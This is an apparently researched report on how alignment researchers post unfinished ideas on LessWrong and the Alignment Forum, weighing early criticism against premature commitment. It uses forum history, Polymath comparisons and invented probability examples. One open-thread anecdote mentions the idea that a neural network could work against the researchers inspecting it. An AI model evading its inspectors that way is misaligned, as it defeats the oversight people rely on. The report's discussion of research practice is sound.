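# Publishing Unfinished Alignment Ideas on Forums: Early Criticism and the Risk of Premature Commitment

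## What does it mean to think in public on an alignment forum?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers worry most about very capable systems, whose errors or misdirected aims might be impossible to correct afterwards. Their work ranges from mathematical models of what an agent is to experiments on language models. They have often published it first on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in posts that no journal had reviewed and that the author sometimes did not yet fully believe.

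Thinking in public means publishing ideas before they are finished so that others can respond while the author is still working them out. Defenders expect this to bring corrections when they are still easy to act on, but critics expect it to tie authors to positions they have not yet tested. Both expectations depend on who reads a post, who is allowed to reply and what the author has at stake, so it helps to know how the two sites work.

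### Why a forum and not a journal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started LessWrong, the older site, in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better, and seeded it with daily essays. Ruby (2019) traces the site's interest in AI to those essays in *LessWrong FAQ*, explaining that they drew in readers who cared about both reasoning and AI. Moderators now tell newcomers in *New User's Guide to LessWrong* that AI seems to be one of the most important topics for humanity, perhaps the most important.

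The same team opened the Alignment Forum as a beta in July 2018 and launched it that October, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The team wrote at the time that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought it could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review", and so help the field form good standards and methods. They also wanted a single place where researchers from many organisations could talk and newcomers could learn. In *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the team listed immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking among a forum's advantages. They also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning roughly that its researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts and methods.

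Much of the argument depends on that last point. A journal's reviewers need some shared idea of what a good result looks like, and alignment researchers did not have one. Still, the builders were describing what they hoped a forum would do, before theirs had a track record.

When *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* appeared on the Forum, one reader replied that a journal would not bring many benefits "(yet)". In March 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced one in *An Alignment Journal*. They say forums avoid the slowness of academic publishing but sacrifice certified quality and standing with institutions. The April instalment describes traditional journals as slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, and machine learning conferences as too concerned with short-term gains in capability. A researcher with a half-worked conceptual argument has had few places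 to take it other than a forum.

### Who may post, and what the votes count

In 2021 the Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. To join, a person needed several existing members to be excited about their work, even if they already worked on alignment for a living. Anyone else could submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence explaining any rejection. In the meantime, the post appeared on LessWrong, where any user could reply. Members' posts also appear on LessWrong automatically, so specialists who think aloud on the Forum have a general audience too.

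LessWrong is easier to join. Anyone can open an account, though moderators review newcomers' first contributions and hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard.

The Forum's rule of thumb is that a thought is welcome if it is worth raising with a colleague in the lab or at a research workshop, which partly explains why so much unfinished work appears there. Early users seem to have wanted this. The team asked 34 of them how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions averaged 4.1, just behind new alignment research based on machine learning, at 4.2.

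Karma is the score that readers' votes give to a post, a comment or a user. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000. A post on both sites has a separate score on each. The moderators ask people to vote up what they want to see more of, and in 2022 they added a separate vote for agreeing or disagreeing with a comment. High karma on an early post therefore shows that readers were glad to have it, but it is poor evidence that anyone checked the argument. Karma also lets authors delete comments on their own posts and ban commenters, once they have 50 for a personal blog post or 2,000 for a post that moderators have placed on the front page.

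Users can post rougher thoughts as quick takes, which are short, informal posts that readers hold to a lower standard than full ones. LessWrong made them an official feature in 2019 under the name shortform. In *Shortform Beta Launch*, Raemon (2019) described wanting to brainstorm when "I'm not even sure the idea is good yet", while people who had followed the train of thought could still contribute. Some of these pieces later grew into major posts.

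The Alignment Forum's early open threads had a similar purpose. They invited researchers to ask small questions, share early-stage ideas and talk more casually. In one thread, a participant complained that colleagues were optimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, without having thought it through. A second participant replied that researchers might sometimes misread a network, but that by default the network would not be exploiting their mistakes. A day later, the second participant published a post that seemed to argue the opposite. When the first participant asked about this, the second explained that thinking longer about the objection had revealed circumstances in which a network would work against the researchers inspecting it, and called this less a change of mind than a clarification.

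Either camp could cite that exchange as evidence. A competent objection arrived quickly and changed a view, which is the benefit claimed for publishing early. A suspicious reader might see premature commitment in the reluctance to call the change a reversal, although it may simply have been a clarification.

LessWrong calls a series of posts a sequence, and any user can create one. This report uses "serial posts" to mean the instalments of an argument published in parts, with later posts building on earlier ones. The Alignment Forum launched with several sequences, at about a post a day, and its builders asked readers for feedback as the posts came out.

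### An unfinished series

Leo Gao's *Alignment Stream of Thought* is a sequence of deliberately rough posts. Gao had not shared some interesting thoughts because they were not fully worked out, but had noticed that writing and posting often helped to make progress on them. The posts therefore went up unfinished, with a warning that Gao might later disown any of them. Gao planned to write a more readable account of the important insights once "less confused".

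Part of the benefit Gao describes comes from the writing itself, so a private notebook might provide it too. Only the part that depends on other people's replies is a reason to publish.

Another writer, Jozdien, borrowed the idea and title of *Alignment Stream of Thought* for a second series, but for a different reason. Jozdien was spending too much time editing, much of it staring at a screen and worrying about framing, and wanted to post small, separate ideas "before I've fully figured them out". The first came from Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, which proposed that a language model has learned which worlds are likely, and that further training on polite, evasive text shifts and narrows that range of worlds. Jozdien admitted that the picture was still too vague for very concrete predictions about what reinforcement learning (training by reward) would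 change.

The post drew 45 karma on LessWrong, 12 on the Alignment Forum, and eight comments. Two comments, a reader's doubt and Jozdien's reply, were about the argument. The other six began with someone asking what "ASoT" stood for and ended with Jozdien creating a proper sequence page. That criticism came promptly and Jozdien acted on it at once, but it had no bearing on whether the idea was right.

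### What each claim would have to get right

Early criticism works as its defenders hope only if people able to judge an idea raise objections that bear on its truth, and do so sooner than the author would have discovered those objections without posting. An author who does not post can still show a draft to three colleagues, submit a paper, or go on thinking alone. If those colleagues would have found the same flaw in the same week, posting did not bring the correction any earlier, even if it drew many comments. The defenders' claim would also fail if serious objections mostly came after the author had spent a year building on the idea, or if comments fixed the wording and little else.

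Lock-in occurs when an author holds a position more firmly than the evidence warrants because they have published it. People tend to publish ideas they already believe and have worked hard on, and either the belief or the work could make them slow to give up an idea even if they had never published it. A stubborn author with many posts is therefore very weak evidence that publishing caused the stubbornness.

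Comparing two researchers who have the same confidence in an idea and have put the same amount of work into it, only one of whom has published it, would settle whether publication causes lock-in. Both would be given the same good objection. If only the published researcher revises more slowly or concedes less than the objection warrants, publication has caused lock-in. The two might instead revise at the same pace, which would mean it had not, or the published researcher might even revise faster, perhaps because readers keep asking about the objection.

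The usual explanation for why publishing might make a difference is public commitment, a statement of one's view that an audience can identify with the person who made it. Forum posts fit that description well, even under a pseudonym, because a user's karma and past posts stay attached to the name. LessWrong's moderators relied on a similar link between post and author in March 2026, when they required authors to mark any text that a language model had written or substantially edited. They explained in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that readers treat a post as testimony to what its author believes, and may ask why the author is so confident.

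An author who expects that question may start collecting answers to it. Thinking up justifications for a stated view instead of testing it is called defensive bolstering. The organisers of the alignment journal have a related worry that open review makes authors and reviewers less honest with each other and "more combative and defensive", so they plan to keep review discussions confidential. They give no data for this, and a defensive exchange doesn't necessarily lead to lock-in, because people can argue fiercely in a comment thread and still change their minds later.

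Early criticism and premature commitment can occur together. An author may get good objections soon after posting but already be unwilling to give up the idea. It's also possible that neither occurs, because nobody competent replies and the author drops the idea a month later without regret. Evidence that posts attract excellent criticism therefore wouldn't show whether posting makes authors commit too early.

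### Persistence and borrowed words

Hard problems take years, and a researcher who dropped every idea at the first objection would finish nothing. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to train an AI system to reveal what it knows, is an example of persistence that outsiders can judge. The team behind it had no full solution, but thought the work was worth continuing because nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches. By the end of 2022, they expected either significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. "Significant progress" is open to interpretation, but the date at least lets readers check what had happened by then. A fair test of persistence is whether the reasons for carrying on would convince someone who had never published on the subject. If they would, lock-in isn't needed to explain why the researchers continued.

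Working on an idea also does not require believing that it will succeed. The participant who doubted the case for interpretability in that open thread still supported the research, reasoning that no approach looked very promising and the field should try many.

The spread of an author's vocabulary is separate from lock-in, which concerns what the author believes. Gao's titles use many terms that other people introduced, such as "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. "Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers" places that term inside a wider category. Gao could use the word without accepting that it marked the right boundary. A shared vocabulary may well steer what a field works on, for better or worse, but an author can abandon a view while everyone else keeps using the words.

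### Terms for the remedies

An author who wants to avoid public exposure can keep a draft private, or get criticism from a review circle, a small group that reads drafts before publication. An author who does publish can begin the post with an epistemic status, a note on how confident the author is and how much work went into the post. The author can also name a crux, a belief whose reversal would change the author's conclusion, so that critics know what to challenge.

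Other remedies commit people to a method but leave the conclusion open. Preregistration means recording a question, method and analysis, and often predictions, before anyone knows the results. A journal reviews a registered report and provisionally accepts it based on its question and method, before the results exist. Process accountability means judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. On a forum, that would mean giving an author credit for testing an idea well even when the idea fails.

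## How much useful criticism does an early post get?

Wei Dai, an independent researcher who has worked largely through mailing lists and forums, argues that open discussion scrutinises ideas better than journal review does. He first argued this in 2017, in reply to people who thought that without academic peer review, researchers would lose too much time to cranks and people repeating refuted ideas. Dai answered that forum readers could easily spot both.

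### One specialist is enough

On LessWrong, Dai judged posts in his own specialty directly and commented on the interesting ones. For other posts, he used votes and other people's comments to decide whether they deserved more attention. If everyone reads this way, each specialist sees all the work in their field unfiltered. Only one of them has to recognise that a piece is promising, because that person's comment will draw in the others. Comments are also public, so careless criticism hurts the critic's reputation.

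This is mainly an argument about finding promising work and ignoring bad work. An author who wants correction also needs a reader to notice a flaw and take the trouble to explain it. A reader who notices a flaw in a stranger's post can easily leave without commenting, while one who likes the idea has an obvious reason to say so.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on readers' willingness to reply. Suppose 50 specialists see a post, and each has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw and writing it up. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An author who asks three colleagues, each with a 30% chance of catching the flaw, does about as well, since 1 − 0.7^3 is about 66%. If each forum reader's chance is 1% rather than 2%, the forum's probability drops to about 40%. And if all 50 share the assumption that hides the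 flaw, a large audience hardly helps.

Some readers disputed Dai's argument at the time. One said that academics had given up on sorting cranks from serious contributors because it took so much effort, and that the commenter had too. Another described a published article that had benefited greatly from two anonymous reviewers, who found important flaws. The reviewers had to look for problems and write a couple of pages each. If the author had just posted the article somewhere, the same two people might have ignored it.

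### What commenters get out of it

Wei Dai returned to the subject two years later in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), which gives specialists a reason to reply. He recommended commenting as a way to improve one's own research, regardless of any benefit to the community. He had noticed that his best ideas came from taking part in forums and mailing lists, yet he was embarrassed to tell people that he mostly commented on other people's posts.

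Commenting helped Dai learn. When he read a post intending to question it, he noticed what background knowledge he lacked, and not wanting to ask a stupid question gave him a reason to acquire it. Commenting also kept him up to date. He had not been following a colleague's work on counterfactual oracles, a proposed design for safe question-answering AI, but he read the latest posts when a contest made him want to take part. Some arguments he first made in reply to someone else turned out to apply more widely, and he expanded them into posts.

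He also found that following many lines of research at once let him combine other people's partial ideas. His example was updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, instead of deciding again after each one. In the 2017 discussion, Dai said the theory probably would not exist without three forums, including LessWrong, which had given him motivation and feedback. He was replying to a commenter who had assumed he came up with it alone.

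Dai's account is good evidence that public discussion can help produce an important idea. It is weaker evidence that discussion corrects mistakes, because he describes fragments coming together rather than a critic showing him that he was wrong. Most of the benefits he lists also go to the commenter, and the post's author gains from them only if what the commenter learns leads to a useful objection. Dai also warned that he might be an extreme outlier in finding comments so easy to write.

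### Why specialists stay silent

By then Dai had already found, at a retreat with many alignment researchers, that the vast majority never posted or commented on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or did so much less than he would have liked. He didn't get a chance to ask them why, so in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019) he listed his own guesses, invited others to add to them and suggested that the LessWrong team run a survey.

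The replies are testimony from people who chose to answer, so they can't be used to estimate how common each complaint was. They probably also understate the problem, since researchers who had stopped reading the site would not have seen the question. They do show how an author can post on a forum full of experts and still get no expert criticism.

Harsh criticism topped Dai's list, followed by downvotes. He also thought that public argument could feel like a contest, which one side "loses" when the other gets more votes. But participants had more to say about criticism that missed the point. One compared it to discussing how a particular shade of green affects an object, only for someone to insist that green doesn't exist. An author may still feel obliged to answer, because bystanders might otherwise assume there is no good answer. But if the objection is to a claim the author never made,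 replying can suggest that the author was tacitly making it.

These complaints show that replies can use up an author's time without helping to improve the idea, so a busy comment section may be less useful than it looks. They don't show that the criticism was wrong. An author is a poor judge of which objections are irrelevant, and the claim that green doesn't exist would matter a great deal if it were true.

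Other authors wanted more replies of any kind. One participant, who described themselves as basically thinking alone, wanted more comments and discussion but wasn't surprised that people who could talk face to face at retreats rarely posted. Another blamed the lack of replies on their own writing, because they thought finished results seem final. They compared this with music forums, where people who post a completed piece get fewer comments than people who ask for help. If that is right, an unfinished idea may attract more criticism than a polished one, which is a reason to post early.

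To measure how much of this criticism is useful, someone would have to read the replies, decide which objections were sound, and check whether the author already knew about them. Counting comments would not be enough, because most of the replies to Jozdien's rough post were about its title, whereas another post might get a single comment that refutes it.

### The price of a careful reply

Several participants found writing much slower than talking. In conversation people can guess, skip details and work an idea out together, whereas readers expect writers to be confident in what they write. One participant thought many readers judged posts against those of the site's best-known essayists, which made posting "super-costly". Another could imagine writing more quick comments, but expected them to contain errors that would reflect badly on their author.

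That last worry complicates Dai's point about reputation. He valued public comment partly because careless remarks hurt the commenter's reputation, but useful objections are often hasty. A specialist who suspects a flaw and has only ten minutes to spare might mention it over lunch and never post it.

Dai later added to his list the lasting public record of having been wrong. One participant proposed, perhaps not entirely seriously, that researchers hire a secretary to take notes on their conversations. If something in the notes later made no sense, they could blame the secretary. A LessWrong developer objected that anyone able to summarise such a conversation well would soon have more important things to do.

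Some people preferred writing. One participant valued having plenty of time to make sure an idea wasn't stupid, and noted that a confused person can easily sound convincing in conversation, even to themselves. Another found writing less tiring than talking. They suspected that the people missing from the forum were mostly those who disliked setting out their thoughts carefully and alone. If so, the forum selects its critics partly by temperament, and researchers who are excellent at discussing ideas in person may never take part.

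### Viewpoint X

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, held back for a different reason. He said most of the audience worked from assumptions about AI safety that he didn't share. He first called these assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint", after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but switched to "viewpoint X" to make clear that he had not defined it precisely.

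When Dai pressed him for details, Shah described several habits of people with viewpoint X. They concentrated on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign each outcome a number based on how much an agent values it. They wanted a chain of logical steps connecting every idea to a complete solution. They had a security mindset, which roughly means assuming that anything that can go wrong will. They also preferred precision to designs that tolerate errors, treating alignment more like a scientific problem than an engineering one. Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and on explicit utility functions, and thought the other habits were reasonable in moderation.

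Earlier in the thread, Shah had looked at roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum and classed all of them, apart from newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from viewpoint X. He could not remember any comments from outside that viewpoint, and he thought votes on his own *Value Learning* series followed the same pattern. Another participant went through the Forum's member list and found that it represented viewpoint X much better than it did the field as a whole.

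A large audience can still miss problems if its members share an outlook. Fifty people who all think in terms of utility functions may find every algebraic slip in a post about utility functions but never ask whether the concept suits the systems that companies are building. An author who doesn't share the audience's outlook will find that most replies argue from premises the author has already considered and rejected. Shah thought it fairly likely that he would not find a critical comment from that perspective useful, though he would still feel obliged to reply.

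Shah's testimony needs some discounting, because he defined the category loosely, sorted the posts himself, and was a party to the disagreement. He may also have been wrong to expect little from critics, since people with different assumptions sometimes notice what colleagues miss. He was also describing the Forum in 2019, and Dai replied that many MIRI researchers already seemed to have backed away from requiring a chain of steps to a full solution. Even so, Shah was the kind of competent dissenter the Forum most needed, and he was having the conversations he found useful elsewhere, with people who shared his view or at least understood it well.

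Dai asked whether recruiting more researchers with other viewpoints would help. Shah said it would help him, but he wasn't sure it would be good overall. He already found discussion between people with different viewpoints hard, and some machine learning researchers who cared about safety had chosen not to engage with viewpoint X because it didn't seem productive.

### Where the attention goes

Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel reached a similar judgement in 2026, while planning their alignment journal. They granted that work posted online spreads extremely fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny. But they called the feedback "extremely uneven" and said that anything except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They thought this was because universities regard forum review as informal, so experts get little reward for the time they spend on it. In *An Alignment Journal*,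 they added that trends and hype can misdirect reviewers' attention.

They were founding an alternative to the forums, so they had an interest in finding the forums inadequate, and they published no data on how many posts had received expert review. Still, their account fits what participants had said seven years earlier, and it points to a weakness in Dai's argument. His readers use votes and comments to choose what to read outside their specialty. This works well only if the early voters are good judges, because everyone else follows them even when they are following fashion. A post that nobody notices in its first few days may never reach the one specialist who could have seen its value or its flaw.

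The journal won't fill this gap for most unfinished ideas. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal welcomes conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", refutations, and failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain the failure. It intends to decline essays that set out a research agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

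After the first announcement, a reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy that was not yet clear even to its author. One of the founders replied that they had been discussing scope a lot, that they could review a field well only if they found a good editor for it, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal. So the authors who most need early criticism will probably still have to look for it on the forums or among people they know.

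### Mathematicians try it in the open

Mathematicians have tested open collaboration under better conditions. In January 2009, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, asked readers of his blog whether they could solve a hard problem together by posting comments, even if the problem did not divide naturally into small tasks. ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) contrasts this approach with the years of isolated work by Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Yitang Zhang, who proved an important result about prime numbers.

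Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns something like tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. A player marks some fixed fraction of the cells, however small, in a grid with k positions along each of n dimensions. According to the theorem, once n is large enough, the marked cells must include a complete line, wherever the marks are. The 1991 proof used advanced tools from other branches of mathematics, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. His project, which he called Polymath, began with a special case.

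The first replies came on 1 February from a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, an Arizona high school teacher and the Fields medalist Terence Tao. More than two dozen people eventually wrote about 800 substantive comments totaling 170,000 words, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009). The average comment was a little over 200 words, long enough for an idea but rarely for a finished argument. Gowers announced a solution within six weeks.

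Public exposure seems to have sped up correction, as defenders of early posting hope it will. Mathematicians usually try many approaches that fail, sometimes after weeks or months of work. Gowers explained in Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* that a line of reasoning that looks promising to one expert often looks obviously fruitless to another, so showing every attempt to everyone saves time. His account is a participant's recollection, and nobody ran the project in private for comparison. But the objections he described were about whether an approach would work, and they came before anyone had spent months on it.

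The organisers had designed the project to produce such objections. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* allowed tentative, incomplete or even incorrect thoughts, because the reason an approach fails often points towards one that works. The ideal comment was a "quantum of progress", a new insight small enough for others to absorb quickly. Showing that an approach had a particular difficulty counted. Participants who planned to think alone for a long time were asked to tell the others, in case someone had a suggestion that would save them effort. Participants kept research in one thread, discussed the project's progress in another and stored settled results on a wiki.

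Even with these rules, six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped with the project, hosted a discussion on his blog about how to enlarge it, and the explanation given there was that even a small contribution required an understanding of the whole. Small groups also did most of the work in later projects. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues (2016) compared these projects with spin-offs in which the same community tackled questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and found that a smaller group dominated the research projects. Evidently, some people who are free to join a discussion still aren't able to criticise the ideas in it.

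Kloumann and her colleagues also asked whether anyone could recognise important comments at the time. They trained programs to pick out comments that participants had marked as highlights, and the best programs did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The programs did better using features of the comment itself than using the reactions to it or the discussion before it. Replies were therefore a rather poor guide to importance even among people working on one well-defined problem, which is a reason for caution in interpreting a forum post's reception.

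The blog's organisers asked readers to mark comments as "Useful" or "Needs Work", but Tao soon noticed that people were also using the buttons to show which comments they liked or thought lame. Another participant pointed out that nobody could interpret six votes without knowing whether ten people or 150 had read the comment.

### Why correction was easier there

Polymath participants agreed on what they were trying to prove. When someone proposed a step, others could check it against the definitions or look for a counterexample, and a counterexample usually settled the argument. Alignment researchers have no such shared target. They still debate which problems are worth solving and whether to use utility functions to describe them, so two competent people can read the same post, find no error in it, and still disagree about whether it helps.

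Some later Polymath projects had equally clear targets. Zhang had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, and a group of mathematicians cut that distance to 4,680 and then to 246, as ThatsMaths recounts. Each improvement came with a number and an argument that others could check. Another project contributed to Tao's 2015 proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of plus and minus ones, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Doing maths on the internet*.

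Not every project did so well. Kloumann and colleagues found that the projects' success varied widely, and warned against generalising too far from a single site. They also wondered whether the rule favouring quick, small comments had made the work less natural for people used to thinking alone for long periods. Tao doubted that the method would suit famous conjectures, because experts already know all the dead ends.

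Alignment authors can make early posts easier to criticise by asking whether a specific inference holds or inviting counterexamples to a stated claim. A reader can check something like that in an afternoon. If a post only sketches a broad picture of how language models think, readers have to work out the details before they can criticise it, and few people will do that for a stranger.

### Machine-written posts

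Since 2025, a growing number of posts written with language models have competed for the same attention. A LessWrong moderator estimated that year that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting accounts of an emergent, recursive process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average closer to eight, up from less than one. Across all kinds of submission, the moderators were handling about 30 new users each morning and probably rejecting more than three-quarters of them for machine-written text. Chatbots may have sent some of these people to the site. When one reader asked several chatbots where to publish such material, all of them suggested LessWrong.

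About eight months later, the same moderator saw fewer of these accounts and more posts that resembled real research. A typical author had spent months with a chatbot running experiments on a model's internals. The write-up sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate. Such posts therefore took more effort to reject than obvious delusions had. Dai's confidence that forum readers can spot cranks with little effort looks harder to defend than it did in 2017.

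LessWrong responded with stricter filters. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from including AI-generated text in their submissions. In March 2026, the team announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that software would also automatically reject established users' posts that scored above a threshold for machine-written text, and that the team was lowering the threshold. The EA Forum's moderators had relied on authors to disclose their use of AI, but some low-effort posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. In July 2026, the moderators switched to automatic labels.

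Such filters estimate whether a person or a language model wrote the text, which is only loosely related to whether the ideas are good. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the LessWrong team that he often dictated a draft, had a language model tidy it up and then edited the result. He listed four widely read posts written with substantial help of this kind, and the team's detector gave all four a score of zero. Evidently a careful researcher can use a model heavily and still pass the filter, and the same is presumably true of careless researchers.

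Another user called writing something oneself a "proof-of-work" that language models greatly reduce. In 2019, researchers complained that writing for the forum took too long, and the effort kept some good critics away. But readers could also infer from that effort that the author thought the post was worth several hours of work. Now that a chatbot can produce a tidy post in minutes, specialists can no longer make that inference when deciding what to read.

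The available figures measure moderators' work and don't show whether genuine posts are getting fewer expert comments. Moderators may be taking on most of the burden, and the alignment journal's editors hope to do the same for their reviewers. Riedel expects them to reject poor submissions by hand at first, but doesn't know how soon they will need automated help.

Newcomers with rough ideas probably have the most to lose. One LessWrong user pointed out that the site had accepted weaker work from students because feedback helped them improve, and that machine-written posts might soon be as good without anyone learning from the replies. The user suggested a separate channel for student contributions. Without something like it, an outsider's sincere but half-formed idea can look much like the submissions moderators reject every morning, and may never reach a reader who could say what is wrong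 with it.

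## What changes when an argument is published in instalments?

An author can drop a standalone early post without affecting anything else. In a series, later posts use the definitions and conclusions of earlier ones, so the timing of an objection matters as well as whether anyone raises it.

Suppose an author defines a term badly in the second of eight posts. If someone points this out within a few days, the author can fix the definition and write the other six posts around the new one. If the objection comes after the seventh post, the author has five later posts to check and perhaps rewrite, and other people may have started using the old definition. Even someone with no attachment to it might decide to keep it and add a footnote. Experiments suggest that stating a view publicly can also make people less willing to revise it, which would make the definition even harder to change.

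Readers also have a reason to delay objecting, since the next post may address their objection. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second post in a 2019 series by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, suggested that programmers could build a search procedure into an AI system so that it would have less need to learn one. A reader asked how this would help if the danger came from the system's learned objective. A co-author replied that it might stop the system from becoming an optimiser at all, and that the next post would discuss objectives. The answer was fair, but a reader who gets a few like it may save further objections until the end of the series, when they are hardest to act on.

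Critics of a later post also have more to read. Someone with a recent PhD in statistics, who came to the same post from another article, could follow individual statements but not how they fit together. An author recommended starting with the introduction and consulting a glossary. A specialist who could check the fifth post of a series in an afternoon may not bother if they have to read the first four as well.

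An objection to part 2 can shape part 3 only if the author has not finished part 3 or is willing to reopen it. Some authors write in instalments and others finish a work before releasing it in instalments, but readers see one post after another either way. In *Reward learning summary*, an author who was writing in instalments admitted that "the process of posting (and some feedback)" had already partly superseded several recent posts. The feedback is mentioned only in brackets, so writing the posts may have prompted more of the changes than readers' comments did.

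### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is an assumption. An author publishes eight posts, and post 2 contains a flaw. At each post from 2 to 8, there is a 30% chance that someone points out the flaw if nobody has already. The author has a 90% chance of acting on the objection if it comes at post 2, and this chance falls by 10 percentage points with each later post. An author who rejects the objection never reconsiders it.

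The objection first comes at post 4 if readers miss the flaw at posts 2 and 3 and then notice it at post 4, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. The author then acts with probability 0.7, so the chance of a fix at post 4 is 0.147 × 0.7 = 0.103. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Post at which the objection first comes | Chance of this | Chance that the author acts | Chance of a fix |
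|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.8 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.7 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.6 | 0.062 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.5 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.3 | 0.011 |
| Total | 0.92 | | 0.67 |

Readers point out the flaw 92% of the time, and the author fixes it about 67% of the time. So in about a quarter of cases, the author hears the objection and leaves the flaw in.

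Suppose the author instead shows the full draft to three private readers. Like the three colleagues in the earlier example, they have a 66% chance between them of catching the flaw. If the author acts on an objection 90% of the time, the chance of a fix is 0.66 × 0.9, or about 59%, which is slightly lower than with the public series.

If the chance that someone notices the flaw in public is only 5% per post, the chance that the author fixes it is 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.95² × 0.7 + … + 0.95⁶ × 0.3) ≈ 0.05 × 3.74, or about 19%.

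The result therefore depends on how likely public readers are to notice the flaw. The series and the private readers do equally well when that chance is about 23% per post. The author's growing reluctance matters much less when few readers notice anything. At 5% per post, an author who stayed 90% willing throughout would still fix the flaw only 27% of the time. At 30% per post, if the author's willingness fell by 20 percentage points with each post instead of 10, the flaw would be fixed 53% of the time, less often than with private readers.

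Waiting to point out a flaw can do as much damage as failing to notice it. If readers notice the flaw as often as in the table but all wait until post 8 to mention it, the chance of a fix is 0.92 × 0.3, or about 28%.

The comparison probably favours private drafts too much. By the time three colleagues see the whole argument, the author has already written six posts that depend on post 2, and rewriting them takes the same work whether or not anyone else has read them. If that work lowered the author's willingness to revise from 90% to 60%, the figure for private reading would be 39%, well below the 67% for an attentive public but still twice the 19% for an inattentive one.

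### Value Learning

Rohin Shah published his *Value Learning* series between November 2018 and February 2019, and wrote part of it during that time. The first chapter mostly collected existing posts by several researchers, and one appeared every two days while Shah worked on the rest. In *Alignment Newsletter 31*, he wrote that he hoped the second part would contain many of his intuitions about the relationship between a person and an AI system acting for them.

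The first of the three chapters in *Value Learning* is about whether an AI system could work out what people want from their behaviour, in the form of a utility function that would be safe to maximise. One post explains why behaviour alone is not enough to identify a person's goal. Suppose one person has a goal R and a way of planning p, which together produce the behaviour p(R). A second person has the opposite goal, −R, and plans by reversing the goal and then applying p. Both people behave identically, but a machine that maximised R would do the opposite of one that maximised −R.

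The second chapter questions whether researchers need to think of advanced AI as maximising a utility function. The third covers other designs, such as systems that learn and follow human norms.

Shah later explained in the thread on *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* that chapter 3 contained the view he actually wanted to get across. He knew it didn't fit viewpoint X, so he wrote the first two chapters to show readers who held that viewpoint how someone might come to think differently. Chapter 3 got fewer votes than chapter 2 and most of chapter 1.

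The scores are still visible on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In its November 2018 archive, four of the six posts in chapter 1 have between 48 and 62 points (GreaterWrong, 2018). The other two, about what goes wrong when a model of human behaviour is mistaken, have 24 and 34. In chapter 3, "What is narrow value learning?" has 23 points, "Reward uncertainty" 26, "Following human norms" 30 and "Human-AI Interaction" 34. The conclusion has 51, but moderators later featured it.

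Shah's explanation fits the scores better than simple fatigue does. Any long series may lose readers, so low scores near the end don't prove that the audience disliked the view, but the two posts about mistaken models came fourth and fifth, and the sixth recovered to 48. *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about, ran at the same time, and four successive posts in it scored 96, 116, 102 and 91. The posts about mistaken models were also the longest in their chapter, which might explain their scores, but "What is narrow value learning?" takes about two minutes to read. However, chapter 3 came two months later, and the audience may have changed.

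For early criticism, comments matter more than votes. The first three posts drew 28, 20 and 27 comments, whereas "What is narrow value learning?" and "Reward uncertainty" drew three each. Readers discussed the preparatory posts at length but said little about the view those posts led up to. Shah's order made sense for persuading people, but an author who mainly wants correction would do better to put the doubtful claim first.

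The early chapters also left Shah with definitions he didn't entirely like. He had defined ambitious value learning in terms of what the best behaviour is, and narrow value learning in terms of how a system actually behaves. In *What is narrow value learning?*, he found it annoying that the broadest version of narrow value learning therefore included ambitious value learning, plus some way of producing the behaviour in practice. The problem was small enough to explain in a few sentences, and he had little reason to revise a chapter published two months earlier.

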